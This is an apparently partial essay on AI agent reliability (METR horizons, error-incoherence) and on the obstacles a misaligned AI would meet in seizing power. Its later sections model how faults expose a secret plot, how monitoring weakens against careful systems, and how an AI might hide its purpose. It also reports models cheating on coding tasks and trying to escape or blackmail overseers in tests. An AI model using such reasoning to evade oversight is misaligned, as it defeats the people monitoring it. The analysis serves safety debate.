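In May 2026 METR estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and its 80% horizon at about three hours. A user who wants the agent to succeed four times in five instead of half the time therefore has to give it tasks less than a fifth as long. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks, which it had enlarged only that January (METR 2026). In mid-August Mythos Preview was still the latest addition to METR's page, which had no horizons for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

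METR's 50% and 80% horizons do not always rise together. When METR added Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, the 50% horizon jumped, with a very wide margin of error, while the 80% horizon stayed at around half an hour, according to the forum discussion *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed from this data*.

Many uses require far more than 80% reliability, but METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Estimates depend on the curve assumed for how success rates fall as tasks get longer. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, Ord's constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes. If the agent's 80% horizon is three hours, METR's type of curve gives just under four minutes, and Hamilton's gives under two. Ord reports a case in which the METR and Hamilton estimates differ by a factor of 20, and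 he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the agents' work as a whole.

### Failing differently each time

An agent that fails a task may make the same mistake every time or a different one on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the balance between the two with a standard formula from statistics:

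error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. The researchers call the share of error due to variance *error-incoherence*. A model with an incoherence of 0 makes the same mistake every time, while at 1 its mistakes have no consistent direction.

The researchers ran several reasoning models, usually at least 30 times per question, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent they were, meaning that a larger share of their error came from variance. This is partly because harder questions take longer. But among runs of the same question, the longer ones were also more incoherent, although they were about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones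 on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measurements only partly support this. Incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If squared bias falls from 10 to 1 and variance from 10 to 5, total error drops from 20 to 6, but incoherence rises from 50 to 83 percent. The tasks also had clear right answers. The researchers worry that if developers train a model towards the wrong target, consistent error could come to dominate as the model gets better.

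Variance is also distinct from friction. A model that doesn't know the answer to a question may guess differently each time, in which case the variance comes from missing knowledge. An execution error can also be consistent, as o4-mini's missing red piece was.

### What checking, retries and decomposition can fix

Extra attempts are a kind of spare capacity, but they help less when they share a weakness. Hägele and colleagues found that when o4-mini answered hard science questions, averaging ten answers cut the variance to about a tenth but left the bias unchanged.

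METR's figures for GPT-5 give a rough idea of what retries can achieve. Suppose an agent always succeeds at a third of its tasks, always fails at another third, and has an even chance on each of the rest, so that it succeeds half the time overall. If every attempt had an independent 50 percent chance of success, five attempts at a task would produce at least one success 97 percent of the time. For this agent the figure is 66 percent, and no number of attempts can raise it above 67 percent.

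Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt. A programmer can sometimes write a test to do this automatically, but a model checking its own work can make mistakes in the check. When Sinha and colleagues told models to check their previous total before each turn, Gemma3 models did better at first, then ran out of room for text sooner because the checks were long. Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check itself. Majority voting only slightly helped the Gemma3 model they tried it on.

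Splitting a task into single steps works well if the model is usually right at every step. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported solving a million-step Tower of Hanoi task without an error, which Pushkin and Abbé credit to this method combined with voting. But somebody has to know where to divide the task and what information each step requires. In a puzzle, the current position is enough. METR describes a typical task of several hours as more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried. An agent that sees one step at a time wouldn't know what had been tried, so splitting the task would replace execution errors with knowledge gaps.

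All these methods are easiest to use when a failed attempt has no lasting consequences. It is easy to average several answers to a question, but Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent acting in the world often cannot undo what it has done. If it deletes the only copy of a file, it has to try again without that file.

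## Which kind of failure a misaligned AI would face

People who fear misaligned AI usually worry that it would try to take power from humans, because power would help it pursue almost any goal. In the tests with running sums and puzzles, researchers gave the model its plan and its facts. A misaligned AI would have to write the plan, find most of the facts and finish before anybody stopped it. It could fail in any of the ways that armies and rocket builders have failed. People who disagree about the danger often disagree about which of those failures a very capable system would avoid.

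### Friction for one side only

The writer Adam Elkus complains in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023) that in stories of AI takeover "it is only human beings that encounter friction". He retells a typical one, in which an AI without a body persuades, bribes and blackmails people into helping it, and governments notice too late. He objects that such a machine would depend on people for every physical step. He considers people the greatest source of friction because they misunderstand, lie, follow their own interests and sometimes act against those interests.

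Elkus's main example is Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Putin planned it largely alone and in secret, and he needed to know who would fight and who would collaborate. Informants, spies and senior officers each passed on what the next person up wanted to hear. Elkus blames the failure on bad planning, bad luck and false beliefs about Ukrainian resistance. The false beliefs were a knowledge gap, since plenty of Ukrainians knew they would fight. But Putin could not close it by asking, because the people he would have asked had reasons to mislead him. An AI that relied on hired strangers would have the same problem, and it could not go and look for itself.

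Elkus also points out that people already cheat the machines that manage them. Uber and Lyft drivers colluded to push up the prices that the companies' software set. Many of the users and clicks that websites record are fake, so an AI that studied people through such data would learn some false things.

These examples show that people frustrate planners, but many planners have taken power with unreliable followers. A plot may need enough accomplices but no particular one, which gives it spare capacity. Putin's subordinates also had cause to fear him, whereas people working for an AI might not know whom they were working for. They would then have less reason to flatter it, but as much reason to cheat it. Elkus grants that his objections do not "decisively refute" the takeover stories, which he calls bad science fiction rather than impossible.

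Compagnoni (2023), in *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, comes close to the opposite view. He thinks a *superintelligence*, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field, would approach the all-knowing mind that Laplace imagined. He accepts that perfect knowledge is impossible because small errors grow, but still concludes that the machine would face no friction compared with humans.

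"No friction compared with humans" seems too strong for any system that still needs human help, though part of the claim is plausible. Two of Clausewitz's sources of friction are danger and exertion, and a machine does not get tired, although Compagnoni speculates that it might develop a constant fear of its own. But language models make slips without being tired, as the running sums showed, and a machine that works through people takes on their friction as well as its own.

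### Control instead of prediction

AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that chaos also limits AI, putting a ceiling on some abilities however intelligent the agent is. If nobody can predict a system, extra intelligence helps less and less, though it does not become useless.

The standard illustration is pinball. Each time the ball hits one of the round bumpers, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. An error the width of an atom, roughly a ten-billionth of a metre, grows to more than two centimetres after 12 collisions, nearly the width of the ball. No realistic player could predict where the ball will go after that.

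Professional pinball players hardly need to predict the ball's path, because they catch the ball on a flipper, stop it, and aim for a ramp that scores points and brings it back. The pseudonymous writer Gwern makes this point in a comment on *You can't predict a game of pinball*, a post that uses the game to argue for limits on intelligence. In Gwern's view, quick control, good prediction and powerful intervention can substitute for one another. For example, a pendulum will balance upside down without any prediction if its pivot vibrates fast enough. Gwern adds that somebody who badly wanted a high score would not have to play fairly, and lists nine ways to cheat, such as hiring a professional or faking the display.

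*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos would also rule out human planning, yet humans carry out many of their plans among unpredictable systems. To show that a superintelligence could do little better, one would have to show that humans have already found nearly all the predictable patterns in the world, and that there is no way around the unpredictable parts. A plan can also succeed without depending on anything unpredictable. In 2021 a reader of the writer Erik Hoel remarked that you don't need a weather forecast if your plan works in any weather. Satellite-guided bombs were an attempt to make bombing work in any weather.

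Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who think superintelligence would kill everyone, expect a machine to plan this way. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that a superintelligence would "overengineer its technology to work regardless of any lingering uncertainty" and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories (quoted in Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

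These replies refute the claim that unpredictability alone would protect people, but they are less convincing as an account of how an AI would win. The pinball player already has the flippers and can see the ball, whereas an AI starting a bid for power has little of the control it is trying to get. Each correction is also another act that somebody could notice. Overengineering is the same as adding spare capacity, and the AI would still have to judge how much to add.

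Running several plans at once also adds little security if they all depend on the same condition. For example, nine ways of cheating at pinball are not much safer than one if they all require the arcade's owner to be away. If discovering one cheat makes him search for others, trying nine may be worse than trying one.

### What a better thinker could work out

A very capable AI should have fewer gaps in its knowledge that reasoning can close. Ariane 5 was lost because nobody compared its flight path with the largest number that its guidance software could hold, though both were on file. A system that had read all the files and could consider them together would probably make fewer mistakes of this kind than a human organisation, where one department often doesn't know what another has written down. This is perhaps the best reason to doubt Elkus's picture, since many of the failures in engineering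 and medicine happened even though somebody already had the relevant facts.

But the records do not contain everything. A participant in the pinball discussion imagined that existing studies put the chance that spinach causes some illness between 30 and 70 percent. In this example, a superintelligence that read every study, blog and shopping receipt might narrow the range to between 56 and 68 percent, but would need new measurements to narrow it further. Gwern answered that nobody knows where such limits lie. The program MuZero could not always predict who would win games between professional Go players, but it learned to play Go better than any human. The first participant replied that Go has fixed rules and players can see the whole board.

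It seems right that nobody can state a general limit, but Go is a poor guide to real-world plans. MuZero could try a losing move millions of times without consequence. Someone who wants to know whether a particular guard takes bribes has to offer him one, and if he refuses, the plan may be over.

Another commenter in the same discussion says that people can design an mRNA vaccine in two days but may need a year or more to test, manufacture and approve it. The commenter was illustrating how much thought alone can achieve, but design takes up only a small part of the total time. A rogue AI would presumably skip the approval, but it would still have to arrange trials and factories without attracting attention. Kraus accepts that a superintelligence might speed up research a great deal, but doubts that inventing radically new technology would be easy, especially for a system only moderately better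 than humans.

Much of what the AI would need to observe is ordinary, such as which alarms people actually answer, whether a supplier delivers on time, and who has a spare key. Hayek's point about scattered knowledge applies here, because most of these facts are never written down and change from week to week. An AI with many copies of itself and access to cameras or messages could collect more of them than a human could. But it would still have to observe them, and each observation could leave a trace.

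The remaining failures would come from chance. A power cut may stop a data centre, or an accomplice may have a car accident on the way to work. An AI could estimate how often such events happen, but not predict the day. Extra copies and alternative routes would help, though less against a failure that affects them all at once, such as a new security update on all the machines the AI uses.

The AI's own mistakes would also count as friction. They seem likely to become rarer as models improve, although some models keep failing at the same step. With information about which steps it often gets wrong, the AI could check or avoid them, so part of this friction is due to missing knowledge, which testing could supply.

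### Opponents who choose

Human resistance needs separate treatment because opponents react to the plan. Cloud cover doesn't depend on how well an air campaign is going, but people who see an AI gaining power may start to resist it. Elkus groups unreliable accomplices with active opponents, but an AI would need different remedies for each. Spare accomplices can make up for one who forgets an appointment, but they are little help if an official cuts off the electricity.

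Some of an opponent's choices are facts that an AI could discover. If a company has already decided what it will do when an agent misbehaves, the AI might find that decision in a document. If nobody has decided yet, there is no decision to find, though the AI could try to predict it from what the company wants. Better reasoning would improve these predictions, but people's responses would also depend on what they happened to discover, and when.

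A misaligned AI's opponents might include other AIs. Kraus suggests that by the time a superintelligence existed, there could be billions of capable AI agents, many with reasons to stop any single one from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humans would not know how to steer those agents, which might cooperate with each other and leave humans out. Kraus thinks that alignment may prove easier than they expect, and that even imperfect alignment might prevent widespread collusion. This dispute is mostly about what the other agents would want, so evidence that plans fail because of friction or missing knowledge does not settle it.

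The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology" and expect it to change industries gradually, as electricity and the internet did. According to the Carnegie Endowment's summary, Kapoor holds that even capable systems need human and institutional choices before they can wield power in the world. For example, a model may know how to run a power station, but somebody still has to connect it to the controls.

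That is a real obstacle, but people can remove it themselves. Another of Hoel's readers thought humanity was more likely to hand decisions over to AI willingly than to be conquered by an AI using robots. In that case, the AI would meet much less of the friction Elkus describes, because it would not have to trick anyone into giving it access.

In the pinball discussion, one participant says that a superintelligence restricted to moves in Go would still lose to an average player who started with enough extra stones. Intelligence can't overcome every disadvantage in resources. Another replies that people who don't worry about AI are giving it as many stones as they can. Both may be right, in which case the outcome depends a lot on how many resources people give an AI before they learn its goals.

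### Whether early attempts would give warning

The stories that Elkus criticises are mostly about a system that is already very capable. Some writers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can, focus more on the flawed systems that would come first. They expect some of these to be overconfident and fail in public. Such a failure is often called a *warning shot* because it would alert people to the danger without destroying them.

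An example with invented numbers shows why the first attempt might come too early. Suppose 100 misaligned systems are secretly preparing to seize power, and each needs ten years to prepare. Each system independently estimates how long it needs, and the estimates average ten years with a standard deviation of two. The lowest of 100 such estimates is typically about five years, so the first system to act is only half ready. With three systems, the lowest estimate is typically a little over eight years.

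The number of independent estimates matters more than the number of systems. Developers often run many copies of a few models, and copies of the same model may well make the same mistakes, so 100 copies could behave more like one system than like 100. A cautious system might also account for the unreliability of its estimate and wait longer. But while it waits, its developers might replace it or another system might act first.

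In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop at the last moment. Any warning would therefore have to come from a much weaker system, and people might draw the wrong conclusion from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, AI companies might argue that the world needed better AI to defend itself.

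Yudkowsky and Soares also think people have already had warnings, and they describe the response as roughly a collective shrug. By August 2025, models had cheated on programming tasks, and in laboratory tests some had tried to escape or to blackmail the people in charge of them. These incidents were easy to dismiss because they happened rarely and in contrived settings, and a slightly more serious attempt would then seem like nothing new.

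Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers cannot learn from a failure as engineers do. When an AI misbehaves, they say, developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it. Engineers could learn more from the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts during a rehearsal on the ground in January 1967. NASA traced its probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, and the pure oxygen in the cabin made the fire worse. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded.

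This fits the history of rockets, where a failure helped most when investigators found its cause. But a warning can be useful without a full explanation. People who don't know why a model attacked something can still limit its access, much as an airline can ground an aircraft before anyone finds the fault.

It is harder to say whether people would do so. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the Covid pandemic did not lead to a ban on the riskiest virus research, even though scientists could not rule out that a laboratory leak had started it. But they also note that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, partly because some officials already wanted to. A minor AI disaster might likewise give politicians an excuse for strict limits if enough of them already favoured such limits.

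Kraus replies that testing the claim that humanity responds badly to shocks would take a book of its own. He also finds the AI takeover story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book implausible for a world with such capable systems. In the story, the company that builds the AI does no real safety testing, intelligence agencies blame the AI's cyberattacks on human hackers, and nobody suspects that the AI started a plague. His criticism resembles Elkus's complaint, except that the humans in this story are unusually incompetent as well as unlucky.

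### Why secrecy matters

An AI whose plan fails unnoticed loses some time but can try again. If people notice the attempt, they can shut the system down, take away its access and watch similar systems more closely, which may prevent another attempt. Friction therefore does more damage to a plan that depends on secrecy, because even a fault that the planner could easily repair may reveal the plan.

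Take a toy example, again with invented numbers, of a plan with 50 steps. Each step has a 2 percent chance of going wrong, and people notice half of the faults. The chance that a given step produces a fault that somebody notices is then 1 percent, and the chance of getting through all 50 steps unnoticed is

(1 − 0.02 × 0.5)⁵⁰ = 0.99⁵⁰,

or about 60 percent. If the fault rate is 0.2 percent instead, the chance is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95 percent.

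Spare capacity improves these odds only up to a point. With a 2 percent fault rate, a plan that could survive no faults would succeed 36 percent of the time. Enough spare capacity for the AI to repair every fault that nobody noticed would raise that to the same 60 percent, but adding more would not raise it further.

Running plans in parallel can make discovery more likely. Suppose the AI runs ten such plans, and discovering one leads people to the rest. The chance that all ten stay hidden is under 1 percent at a 2 percent fault rate, and about 60 percent at a 0.2 percent fault rate. The AI would do better if its plans looked unrelated, but planning them separately would make it harder to share what it learned.

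Watching more closely helps the defenders a lot against a careless system and rather little against a careful one. If people noticed nine faults in ten instead of half, the chance of staying hidden would fall from 60 to 40 percent for the system with the 2 percent fault rate, but only from 95 to 91 percent for the other. Defenders who expect an AI to give itself away by blundering may therefore be relying on a protection that weakens as AI improves. (A more reliable system might also attempt a longer plan. With ten times as many steps and a tenth of the fault rate, its chance is back to 60 percent.)

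The example assumes that faults are independent and that only faults attract attention. The share of faults that people notice is also a guess, and recorded cases would be a poor basis for estimating it because they leave out the ones nobody detected. A step that goes perfectly may also attract attention. In the comments of the newsletter Understanding AI, one reader argues that a program borrowing spare computing power on other people's computers would make them draw more electricity and run hotter, and that somebody would eventually track it down. Another replies that an AI could make itself so useful that people would give it the power it needed. It would then have to hide only its purpose.

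People can also look directly for signs of a plot. Kraus suggests using cheap language models to read a more capable system's memory, messages and other output. This might catch steps that went as the AI intended. But if the monitors all missed the same things, adding more of them would help little.

Secrecy also makes it harder for the AI to learn, as it did for the planners of Operation Eagle Claw. An AI that had to hide would have to either risk exposure by testing a step or leave the step untested. So it might never learn some things that it could find out only by observation, even if the test was easy and needed few resources.

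Defenders suffer friction too. They misconfigure their systems, overlook alarms and fail to pass on what they know, and if real plots are rare, most of the alarms they get will be false. An imperfect plan could therefore still succeed if it went wrong less badly than the defence. But if a single mistake would ruin the AI's plan while the defenders can recover from many, the AI may lose even with much less friction than they have.
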